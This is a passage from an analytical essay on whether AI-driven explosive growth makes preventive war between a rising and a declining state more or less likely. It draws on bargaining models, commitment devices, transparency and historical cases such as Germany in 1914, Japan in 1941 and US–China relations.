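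Real governments would be less certain of the danger than the model's State A, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose State A sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that State B would gain it if it is, and a 50 percent chance that State B would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12.5 percent, already below the 20 percent limit. Patell and Guest add that a promise may need to last only until the weaker state catches up. They think several modest measures together might then be enough, although none would reassure a government that was sure its rival was aggressive and would soon be dominant.

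### Why money pledged today loses its force

State B could deposit a bond that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. But explosive growth shrinks the bond relative to what is at stake. The table tracks a bond worth 5 percent of State B's current yearly output, assuming State B has promised State A 50 percent of output and would save 10 percent by breaking its word.

| Growth in output | Bond as a share of yearly output | Time in which the savings from breaking the promise exceed the bond |
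|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 0.5% | 18 days |
| 100-fold | 0.05% | 2 days |
| 1,000-fold | 0.005% | 4 hours |

A larger bond would not solve the problem. If State B's entire capital stock were worth three years of its present output, a bond that size would be worth only 0.3 percent of a year's output after a 1,000-fold expansion. Patell and Guest suggest making the bond out of things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They also suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, but State B could break its promise to do so.

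Ownership stakes would solve the problem of shrinking value because their value would grow automatically, but State B would be no more likely to honour them. If State A owned a tenth of State B's AI companies and data centres, its holding would rise 1,000-fold in value along with them. State B's gain from confiscating the holding would rise by the same factor, and State A would have no court to turn to if the data centres were on State B's territory.

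The location of the assets therefore matters as much as their value. State B could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. Patell and Guest consider this promising because State B could still use its deposit, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if State B broke its word. The threat would grow with State B's economy if State B kept the same share of its chips there. But a state whose stock of chips doubled every year could lose a fifth of it and recover in about four months. It might accept that delay if it expected to gain permanent dominance by breaking its word.

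An escrow agreement also has to specify when State B gets its assets back. If it gets them back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then, collect them and attack. The holder could instead keep them until several years after State B reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give State A time to negotiate or catch up. State B might also take them back by force. If the holder could destroy them as soon as State B attacked State A, State B would have to strike State A and the holder at the same time.

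### Removing the ability to do harm

State B would not need a penalty if it could make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version would train State B's AI systems to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, even if their own government ordered it. Another would leave the systems without the abilities such an attack requires.

The guarantee would have to hold whatever State B did with the technology. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Even an AI system that would never design a weapon could make discoveries that people used to build one, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system passes on to the next, but warn that it could prevent people from correcting an AI with bad goals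 or lock in the principles of whoever wrote it. State A would also have to confirm that State B had no secret AI projects.

Limits on weapons might be easier. In the 1980s, Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. A weapon that fired only after an enemy attack would have to detect the attack, and either side might try to fool it. Each government would also favour detection criteria that it secretly knew how to fake. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would need to detect only its own location. But State B would have to put such limits on a large part of its arsenal, and State A would have to be sure that State B was not building unrestricted replacements.

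A broken promise could also trigger an automatic punishment, such as cutting power to State B's military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return if a party reported serious non-compliance, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A dominant state might find a way to block such a trigger, and a false alarm could disable its defences even though it had kept its promise.

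### What sharing the benefits can achieve

Proposals to share the benefits of AI raise *s*, the share State B promises. Their effect on the danger of war depends on what State B shares. State B can stop a yearly payment at any time, so State A has to trust it every year. It cannot take back a published cure or an AI model that people in State A have downloaded. Factories and robots on State A's territory fall in between, because State B could destroy them but could not easily reuse them itself.

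Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise benefits that rivals would also enjoy, such as progress against disease. These would give State A something to lose by attacking State B's AI industry. But better medicine may not be enough for a government that fears for its survival. The most reassuring transfers, such as advanced AI and the means to run it, would also strengthen State A's forces. In the inequality, they would raise *f* as well as *s*, and State B would lose part of its lead.

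Many governments would probably prefer to share consumer goods and keep their lead. That arrangement depends most on trust, because State A would be comfortable only as long as State B chose to keep sharing.

### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength. Suppose State B, the rising state, has a 20 percent chance of winning a war over a territory today, both states have a discount factor of 0.8, and war would cost State A a tenth of the territory's value. In the usual two-period model, State A attacks if it expects State B's chance to rise above 47.5 percent.

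Chadefaux then lets the two states bargain over weapons as well as territory. If State B's chance of winning a war would otherwise rise to 70 percent, State B can give up enough weapons to hold that chance at 47.5 percent. State A then stays at peace, and State B also does better. If using the whole territory for one period is worth 1, State B gets 0.46 from peace and less than 0.36 from war. In this model, power shifts never lead to war, however large or fast they are.

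States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, according to Chadefaux, the United States scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones, partly to calm British fears of its rapidly growing navy. The European Coal and Steel Community, created in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. This arrangement let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning if Germany began to rearm. A similar authority for AI chips and data centres might let State B grow while allowing State A to see how State B was using them.

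The solution is less reliable when the same assets provide both income and military power. State B could scrap battleships and stay rich, but its automated economy depends on the chips it would have to give up. Chadefaux shows that war can then occur if the two states value the future differently. State A needs a large concession now to protect its later position, and an impatient State B will refuse. China, for example, might refuse to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours.

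Chadefaux guesses that autocracies are more patient than democracies, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. China and the United States would fit that description if the United States automated first. But Chadefaux warns that it is hard to observe how much a state values the future.

State B also cannot hand back knowledge. Chadefaux replies that knowledge matters mainly in combination with material forces, which State B can reduce. In one of the paper's illustrative formulas, power is proportional to *M*^*α* × *I*^(1−*α*), where *M* is material capabilities and *I* is immaterial ones such as knowledge. If *α* is one-half and AI makes State B's knowledge 100 times as effective, State B would have to cut its material capabilities to a hundredth of their previous level to leave its power unchanged, which few governments would agree to do.

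Some capabilities may also be impossible to divide. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and superintelligence might work the same way. Any concession by State B might then be too small to reassure State A or so large that it endangered State B instead.

### Making the prize smaller

Another remedy lowers *w*, what State A could gain by attacking. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, argue that a rising state can do this by keeping its trade barriers. The barriers reduce the value of the market State A would win, while leaving State A the prospect of a larger market if it stays at peace. They do not slow the other state's rise.

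In the model, State B removes the barriers after the power shift, when doing so no longer tempts State A to attack. A war before then would leave the barriers in place permanently. Suppose State A's chance of winning is about to fall from 60 to 40 percent and the discount factor is 0.8.

| Trade before the power shift, relative to its full potential | Cost of war to State A needed for peace, in years of full trade |
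|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 80% | 0 |

In this example, keeping a fifth of trade blocked is enough to prevent war, even if war's only cost to State A is the trade barriers that would remain afterward. By the same logic, a larger market makes preventive war more likely, because Liu and Wen treat the cost of war as fixed. They use the model to explain why the United States began a trade war with China in 2018, after trade had grown rapidly for years following China's entry into the World Trade Organization. They use "war" mainly to mean tariffs and embargoes, though they say it can also mean fighting.

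The remedy works poorly for automation. In the model, the balance of power shifts even if trade stays restricted, so State B can safely remove the barriers afterwards. If automation itself causes the shift, delaying automation also delays the shift, and the danger returns when growth begins. State B also might not want to delay. Liu and Wen find that if the two sides' combined losses from war are small enough, a rising state would rather open its market and fight.

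State A could instead try to slow State B's rise through sabotage or other low-level conflict, which political scientists call "hassling". Liu and Wen cite earlier work by Peter Schram showing that hassling can prevent a full war. But in *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram finds that being better at hassling can lead to worse outcomes when the rising state does not know how good its rival is at it. The rising state then cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking hassling or war.

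### Relying less on promises

State A can also protect itself, which raises *f*. If State B promises 60 percent, it needs to be twice as trustworthy when State A is defenceless as when State A can defend 40 percent. Frelinger and Mueller recommend this kind of resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy, and its main advantage is that a country's safety depends less on a rival's intentions. However, State B could mistake State A's preparations for a plan to attack and survive the retaliation.

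Mazarr combines resilience with formal promises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would each pledge not to attack the other's AI projects, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI-based capabilities. The pledge not to attack mainly reassures the country that is ahead. The country that is behind fears what its rival will do after automating, so it needs a promise of restraint in using the new capabilities.

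Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He expects AI to progress gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either side absolute dominance. If he is right, State A could test State B's promises while it still had some ability to respond. But he also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. If both countries did so, neither would have much time to see whether the other kept its promises.

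### Treaties that AI enforces

AI might also let states make commitments in ways they never could before. Delaney suggests better lie detection, which could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. This would help State A judge the current government, but it could not show what the next one would do. Delaney also suggests an AI system that is unwilling to help its own country disempower others, but this faces the same difficulties as any foreclosure guarantee.

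More ambitiously, the two states could jointly build an AI system to enforce their agreement. Rival great powers have never had a third party that could enforce agreements between them, partly because neither would trust an institution that the other might capture. An AI system might fill that role if both states had inspected it and it controlled enough weapons or essential infrastructure to punish either of them.

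State B would have to hand over this control before it became dominant, since afterwards it would have little reason to do so. State A would also want an early agreement, because the terms would probably reflect each side's strength at the time of signing. But AI reliable enough to enforce a treaty might arrive only after State B had gained its lead. Each government would have to make sure that the AI didn't secretly favor the other. If the arrangement worked, it could preserve an unfair settlement for as long as the AI system lasted.

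### When growth does not solve the problem

State A needs no promise from State B if the share it can defend later, *f*, is at least as large as what it could win now, *w*. If decline pushes *f* below *w*, State A faces the commitment problem that Powell (2006) traces to large, rapid power shifts. No amount of growth then solves the problem if State B would gain more by breaking its word than it would lose, and if State B cannot give up enough of its new power without also giving up the growth.

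Growth makes the second condition more likely to hold. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of an article written with Debs, says that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments. If a rival can see such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace follows. State B can cancel a weapons programme and stay prosperous, but it would lose far more by cancelling the automation of its economy.

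Growth can help if war would destroy enough of it to bring *w* down to *f*. But if State A expects to become defenceless, *f* is zero, so State A would need some trust in State B's promise unless war would destroy everything.

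## Whether rivals can see each other's progress and intentions

In the bargaining examples so far, State A and State B both know how strong each is and how fast that is changing. If they don't, they can end up at war even when neither is declining and both would keep their promises. This is the information problem. Automation could make it worse, because much of the progress is in software that outsiders cannot see.

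### How misjudging a rival leads to war

Suppose State A makes State B a single offer for dividing the pie, and war would destroy a fifth of it. State B is either weak, with a 40 percent chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 60 percent chance. State B knows which it is, but State A does not. War is worth 0.32 of the pie to a weak State B and 0.48 to a strong one.

If State A offers 0.48, State B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and State A keeps 0.52. If State A offers only 0.32, a weak State B accepts, and State A keeps 0.68. A strong State B refuses and fights, which leaves State A with 0.32 on average. The low offer gives State A more on average as long as it believes the chance that State B is strong is below 44 percent. State A may therefore knowingly run a large risk of a war that the higher offer would have prevented.

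As in the earlier examples, a larger pie does not affect State A's willingness to gamble on war if war still destroys a fifth of it. That willingness depends much more on how uncertain State A is and on changes in the share that war would destroy.

| Situation | Greatest risk of war that State A should run |
|---|---|
| The example above | 44% |
| State B's chance of winning is either 40 or 80 percent | 62% |
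| War destroys 90 percent of the pie | 2% |
| The pie grows tenfold, but war still costs each side only a tenth of the original pie | 91% |

Growth could therefore raise the risk of war by making a rival's strength harder to estimate, even if it had no other effect. Nuclear weapons, however, strongly reduce that risk.

State B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak State B would say the same to get a better offer. Proving its strength may also reduce its advantage. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning, and explaining how Japan planned to defeat them would have made the plan less likely to work. The same applies to secret software capabilities. If State B has found a way into State A's command networks, it cannot demonstrate this without helping State A fix the vulnerability.

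Fighting soon shows each side how strong the other is, but in a nuclear war they may have no time to learn from it.

### Secret investment and mistaken preventive war

Hidden information can also combine with a commitment problem. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) model a state that can secretly invest in a large, rapid increase in its military power. Its rival sees only a noisy signal of whether it has invested before deciding whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the investment pays off and power shifts.

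If a shift in power would harm the rival less than a war would, the rival tolerates it. If the shift is larger and the investment behind it is easy to see, the threat of attack deters the investment, and peace follows. War becomes possible when the shift is large and a state might be able to hide its preparations.

In a simplified version, suppose State B gives up 2 units to run a secret weapons programme that, if completed, transfers 10 units from State A to State B. A preventive war ends the programme, but State A loses 4 units and State B loses 5. If the programme exists, State A has some chance of detecting it, and there are no false alarms.

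State A attacks whenever it detects a programme, because it would rather lose 4 than 10. With a 60 percent chance of detection, State B can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 from starting a programme, which is less than the programme costs. State B therefore doesn't start one, and State A has no reason to attack. With a 40 percent chance of detection, State B can expect 4, so a programme is worth the cost if State A doesn't attack when it detects nothing. State A knows this, so it can no longer be confident that State B has no programme when it detects none.

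Below a detection rate of about 53 percent, neither side has a single best choice. If State B always armed, State A would always attack, and State B would then do better not to arm. But if State B never armed, State A would have no reason to attack, and State B could arm safely. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its own.

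| Chance that State A detects a programme | Chance that State B starts one | Chance that State A attacks after detecting nothing | Overall chance of an attack on a State B that has no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| 20% | 45% | 71% | 39% |
| 40% | 53% | 50% | 24% |
| 50% | 57% | 20% | 9% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch one against a rival that is not arming. In the example, if State A loses 2 from war instead of 4, it will attack on weaker suspicion. This deters some secret programmes, but with a 40 percent chance of detection, the overall chance of attacking an innocent State B rises from 24 to 35 percent.

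Growth matters here if it raises the stakes faster than the costs. Suppose a completed programme would transfer 100 instead of 10, and nothing else changed. To deter State B reliably, State A would then need a 93 percent chance of detecting a programme, up from 53 percent. If its chance of detection were lower, State A would attack whenever it thought the probability of a hidden programme was above 4 percent, down from 40 percent. If the costs also rose tenfold, the two thresholds would stay at 53 and 40 percent.

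Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors later found that it was far more advanced than Western governments had thought. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. In March 2003, international inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

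The inspectors' report could not settle the matter for the American government, which thought Iraq might have deceived the inspectors again. American leaders also expected an easy victory, which in the model makes a government more likely to attack on weak evidence. Critics of the war argue instead that the Bush administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and overstated the evidence. If they are right, better inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

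Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. State A would need much stronger suspicion before attacking a nuclear power, unless it thought sabotage could stop the programme at little risk.

### What automation hides and what it shows

Explosive growth would be hard to hide. It would require power plants, chip factories, data centres and eventually robot factories, which are large and slow to build. Satellite images can show them, as with Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, and an economy growing 30 percent a year would also show up in trade and electricity data. By the time the trade and electricity data were clear, however, the leader might already be far ahead.

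Buildings show how much computing a country could do, but not how well it uses its chips. Suppose satellite images show that State B has doubled its stock of chips in two years. If better algorithms have also tripled each chip's output every year, State B's capacity for AI work has risen 18-fold. State A could test the models that State B's companies release, but those companies may keep better ones for their own research. Smuggled chips can also make estimates of the hardware unreliable.

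It may be even harder to tell what the computers are for. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work exactly the same way, so a treaty limiting military AI would require inspectors to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone".

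The similarity matters because evidence changes a belief only if it fits one explanation better than another. Suppose State A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that State B is preparing to dominate it, and sees State B build an enormous data centre. If State B would build the centre whatever its aims, State A should still think the chance is 20 percent. If a peaceful State B would build it only one time in ten, and a hostile one always would, State A should raise its estimate to 71 percent. Enriching uranium far beyond what power stations need provides this stronger kind of evidence, but little that a country builds for automation does.

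Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for systems that met the standards and shut companies that failed to meet them out of valuable markets.

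Such standards might reassure State A that an ordinary data centre really was ordinary. They would do less to reveal undeclared military systems, since a government hiding one would not label it. They also could not stop State B from later spending its civilian income on weapons.

### Ambiguity, speed and mistaken beliefs

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger may come before AGI arrives. In a long "pre-AGI zone", governments would be deeply uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions, and could easily miscalculate. Kreps argues a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give governments consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. AGI itself might then reduce misunderstandings by helping governments make better predictions.

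If false alarms are a steady danger, a longer period of uncertainty raises the total risk of a mistaken attack. If each year of uncertainty carried a 3 percent chance of such an attack, ten years would carry a 26 percent chance and two years only 6 percent. A faster race could shorten this period, but it could also make the real shift in power larger, giving the declining state a stronger reason to attack. In the earlier bargaining example, when State A's decline came in one step instead of two, half as much growth was enough to make it attack.

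Kreps's argument also requires the race to be open, but racing gives companies and governments reasons to keep secrets. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter in the collection, thinks the main danger is the speed of the competition. He argues that it pushes companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences become more serious as AI grows more capable. The collection's editors think the disagreement probably depends on how harmful competitive pressure is and whether it makes openness less likely even after AGI exists.

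Karl Mueller adds that governments act on their beliefs about AGI, even when those beliefs are wrong. Fearon may be right that AGI could not enable a disarming nuclear strike, but leaders who feared that a rival was close to that ability might still attack. Their fear would also be hard to disprove, because even if State B showed that its current AI system could not find State A's submarines, it could not show what its next system would be able to do.

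Mueller's point complicates the case for a quick, open arrival, because two governments could see the same system and disagree about what it meant. In the RAND exercises described by Predd and colleagues, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the United States had to respond, which in turn depended on how they each defined AGI. More information about a rival's model might not have led them to agree, since they disagreed about which facts mattered.

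Governments can misread intentions even when they can see what the other side is doing. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A simulation cannot show how often real governments would make this mistake, and this one concerned a crisis rather than long-term growth. Still, it suggests that the gestures of restraint discussed in the previous section could have the wrong effect if the sender alone decides what they mean.

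### Concealment and covert attacks

A state that fears attack may want its rival to see less. Mueller lists concealing AGI facilities among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed, along with hardening them and making them more resilient.

In the example of the secret programme, concealment could either prevent war or cause it. If it raised State A's loss from a successful attack from 4 to 12, State A would never attack, because its loss from even a completed programme would be only 10. But if concealment left the loss from an attack at 4 and cut the chance of detection from 60 to 40 percent, it would turn a stable peace into frequent war. Hardening and spare capacity avoid this risk, because State B can use them to protect a data centre without hiding it.

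Mueller also considers threats of retaliation, which depend on identifying the attacker. It would be obvious who had launched a large missile strike, but perhaps not who was behind a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. A state that expected to remain anonymous would have less reason to fear retaliation. States could also be blamed for things they had not done. If State B's data centres suffer ten serious accidental failures for every one caused by sabotage, any one failure has only about a 9 percent chance of being an attack, though leaders might judge that chance very differently during a crisis.

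Mueller's remaining approach is to offer a rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as greater transparency or an agreement to share technology. Sharing technology can help even if the rival is already well informed. The effect of transparency depends on what the rival learns.

### When more transparency could backfire

Openness calms a rival only if the truth is less alarming than what the rival already believes. In the earlier model of growth and power shifts, suppose State A does not know whether its chance of winning a war will stay at 60 percent or fall to zero. The table shows how likely State A must think the fall is before it attacks.

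| Size of each later pie, relative to today's | If war destroys 20 percent of everything | If war destroys 95 percent of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | State A never attacks |
| 2 | 14% | State A never attacks |
| 10 | 3% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 8% |

Like the original model, these figures probably overstate how readily a government would risk a nuclear war, but they show that the larger the future economy, the less evidence State A needs before it attacks.

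Transparency can make war more likely. Suppose the economy will grow tenfold and a war would destroy 95 percent of everything. If State A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will become defenceless, it stays at peace. State B then opens its laboratories and reveals the truth. Half the time, State A learns that it is safe and stays at peace, as it would have done anyway. The other half of the time, it learns that it will become defenceless, and it attacks. The risk of war has risen from zero to 50 percent.

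If State A had started out 90 percent sure that it would become defenceless, it would have attacked if there had been no inspection. Opening the laboratories would then prevent war in the 10 percent of cases in which State A was wrong. Transparency is therefore most useful when a rival already expects, wrongly, to become defenceless.

State B cannot always avoid the problem by staying silent. If a harmless State B could easily prove that it was harmless, State A would take its refusal to do so as a sign of danger. A refusal is less informative if State B has other reasons to keep secrets. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond if he refused to readmit inspectors. A country that opened its AI laboratories to reassure one rival might likewise expose its weaknesses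 to another.

Inspections can also make an attack easier. Inspectors checking that a data centre does civilian work may learn where its electricity comes from, how it is cooled and which failures would shut it down. They might also learn enough about the models to help their own country copy them. Copying could reassure State A by slowing its decline, but State B would lose part of its lead and might then have its own reason to fear the future.

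Even perfect transparency may not produce the peace that Debs and Monteiro predict if the power shift comes from automation. Suppose the investment in the example of the secret programme would also give State B an economic gain of 100, and an attack would stop the investment only half the time. State B could then expect a gain of about 50 even if State A attacked, far more than the 7 it would lose from the war and the cost of the programme. State B would therefore invest even if State A could see it doing so.

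State A would still attack, even though neither state had misunderstood the other. An even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 is worth 5 to State A, which is more than the 4 it would lose by fighting.

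## What past growth, power shifts and experiments show

Great powers have often grown more slowly than a rival in the past two centuries, but they have not started many preventive wars, so slower growth alone is not enough to cause one. The table compares five cases in which a great power had reason to fear for its future position.

| Potential attacker and its rival | Attacker's growth per year | Rival's growth per year | Result |
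|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1900–1913 | 3% | 3% | War in 1914 |
| Japan and the United States, 1920–1938 | 6.7% | 1.2% | War in 1941 |
| Britain and the United States, 1870–1913 | 1.9% | 3.9% | Peace |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1946–1950 | 3% | 11% | No direct war |
| United States and China, 1990–2020 | 2.3% | 9% | Peace so far |

The figures for Japan and the United States come from Bonfatti and O'Rourke and cover only industry. The figures for China's rise come from the World Bank, and the rest are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The rival was growing faster than the potential attacker in the three rivalries that stayed peaceful, but not in the two that led to war. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that Germany and Japan feared something more specific than a rival's faster growth.

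### Germany in 1914

Russia's army worried German generals more than its economy did. In 1914, Russia adopted a programme that would add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. French loans were also helping to pay for railways that would let Russia mobilise faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened to ruin the plan. Germany's chance of winning a war was about to fall, even though its economy was keeping pace with Russia's.

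According to the German foreign secretary Gottlieb von Jagow, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should start a war while it could still hold its own. The banker Max Warburg gave Kaiser Wilhelm II the opposite advice in June. As Warburg remembered it, the Kaiser wondered whether Germany should attack before Russia was ready, and Warburg replied that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace.

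Warburg's advice resembles the abundance argument because he saw growth as a reason to wait. Moltke was worried about the military balance, which he thought peace would make worse. Both men could have been right, since they were measuring different things.

Historians disagree about how much the preventive motive explains the First World War. The war grew out of a crisis over the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, and alliances and mobilisation plans helped it spread. Fritz Fischer and his followers argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, while other historians spread the blame among several governments. Moltke had also called for war in December 1912, so the motive was present for a year and a half without causing one.

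Bonfatti and O'Rourke think that dependence on imports helps to explain the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, and Britain's decision to join the First World War. But they think the war itself had other origins, and they do not claim it as a case that supports their theory.

### Japan in 1941

Between 1920 and 1938, Japan's industrial output more than tripled, while American output rose by about a quarter. The Great Depression accounts for part of the difference. Growth alone would have given Japan a strong reason to delay war.

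But its industry depended on imported materials. Bonfatti and O'Rourke report that on the eve of the war Japan produced only 17 percent of the iron ore and 20 percent of the crude oil it used. It imported all its nickel and bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. The United States had supplied two-thirds of Japan's oil in 1936. A group of Japanese officers believed that future wars would be long and that a country relying on foreign supplies would lose them.

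They tried to solve this by conquering the sources. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, but the war in China used up so much material that Japan came to depend even more on Western suppliers. It also made those suppliers hostile. The United States banned exports of scrap iron, steel and aviation fuel, and in July 1941 it cut off oil. President Roosevelt had not intended a complete oil embargo, but the State Department officials who carried out the policy turned it into one.

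Japanese leaders could then predict when their power would decline. Their oil stocks would run down within about two years. Naval planners expected Japan's fleet to shrink from about 70 percent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to 30 percent in 1944, as the United States completed ships it had already ordered. Japan's share of the two fleets combined would fall from 41 to 23 percent. The cabinet and the military chiefs debated war for months, knowing that the United States was much stronger in the long run, and the shortage of materials became an argument for fighting immediately.

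Monteiro and Debs attribute the same decision to stronger powers' ability to restrict Japan's growth, which would have given Japan a motive even if its military position had not been worsening. The two accounts are hard to separate in this case because the embargo both restricted Japan's growth and weakened its forces.

Japan could also have found a way out by withdrawing from China, as the United States wanted, but its leaders refused to give up what their army had fought for. Japan's decline therefore resulted partly from its leaders' own choices, and a model that takes the power shift as given leaves this out.

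### Britain and the rising United States

The British and American economies were about the same size in 1870, but by 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times as large. In 1902 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote privately that America was bound to forge ahead, and that Britain had missed its one chance to limit American power by not intervening in the Civil War. The British cabinet had discussed mediating in that war in 1862 and decided against it.

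By the time of Salisbury's letter, Britain was making concessions instead. It had accepted arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana and had given up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. It soon reduced its naval forces in the region. The United States never made a binding promise about how it would use its growing power.

This is the best historical evidence that a declining power can accept a permanent loss of position, but it does not show how much shared growth contributed to Britain's acceptance. Britain shared in American growth because its investors owned American railways and its people ate American wheat. Several other conditions also favoured peace. The United States kept an army of only about 100,000 men and made most of its demands in the Americas, while Germany was building battleships much closer to Britain. Canada would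 have been hard to defend, and Britain and the United States had a common language and similar political institutions.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. In July 1949, American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

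Some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared, and others still called for an attack after the Soviet test. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to bring about peace. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites. President Truman rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, also rejected it as morally repugnant and said a first strike probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

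Burdette and Demelash warn that a state might attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which is somewhat reassuring, but its nuclear advantage was limited. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. American restraint may therefore be better evidence of the limits of those weapons than of how a government would behave if it expected to win quickly and with few losses.

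Economic growth probably had little effect on the American incentive for preventive war against the Soviet Union. The Soviet economy was recovering quickly from World War II, but in 1950 it was still only about a third of the size of the American one. Americans feared that the Soviet atomic bomb would shift the balance of power.

### The United States and China

At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from 6 percent of the size of America's in 1990 to about 70 percent in 2020. Agee (2025) concludes that China has clearly risen by the usual measures, which include narrowing the economic and military gap with the dominant power. There is no public evidence that the American government seriously considered attacking China to stop its growth.

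The United States did consider attacking China much earlier, in 1963 and 1964, when China was very poor. American officials studied ways to destroy its nuclear weapons programme and asked whether the Soviet Union would help or stand aside. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. As in the Soviet case, American leaders worried more about a coming weapon than about economic growth.

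By 1990, China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Many American officials also expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, so they did not necessarily see its growth as a threat. The two economies became closely connected. According to a commentary published by Tufts University, China and the United States can harm each other through commerce instead of weapons, and China depends more on their trade than the United States does. Since the late 2010s, the United States has used tariffs and export controls to slow China's progress in some industries.

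China's rise suggests that a declining power can tolerate very fast growth in a rival, at least when war would be nuclear. But that growth took thirty years. If one country grew 30 percent a year and the other 2.5 percent, the same change in relative size would take about ten years, and governments would have much less time to adjust. The United States and China could also still go to war. Political Violence at a Glance describes preventive war between them as a less pressing but more serious danger than an American war with Iran.

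### What longer lists of cases can show

The political scientist Graham Allison collected 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. If the cases were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere between about 48 and 93 percent. They are not, because Allison had to decide which rivalries counted. Two of the four peaceful cases also came after 1945, when nuclear weapons had made war much more destructive.

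The stronger state did not always start the wars that followed a change in power. Monteiro and Debs quote A. F. K. Organski, an early theorist of power transitions, who observed in 1968 that the weaker side had started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century. Japan in 1941 and Germany in several of its wars fit this pattern. There are therefore few historical examples of a dominant state attacking a rival simply because the rival was catching up.

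Nuclear-armed great powers have avoided full-scale war with each other for the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the usual statistical standard, it rules out only an annual risk above about 4 percent. A risk of 2 percent a year would have left a 21 percent chance of no war over the whole period.

### Statistical studies of growth and war

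Statistical studies can draw on many more cases because they include smaller countries. Boehmer (2010), in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, tested a global sample of states from 1875 to 1999. Several years of economic growth raised the risk that a state would enter a violent conflict with another state. Neither growth in military spending nor economic slowdowns raised that risk.

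Boehmer's explanation is that growth makes a country's leaders more determined, so they are more willing to respond in kind and to escalate when another state threatens or uses force. Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, also find that growth makes war more likely, for individual states and for pairs of states. They attribute this to optimism among leaders and the public, and find that trade and democracy reduce the danger.

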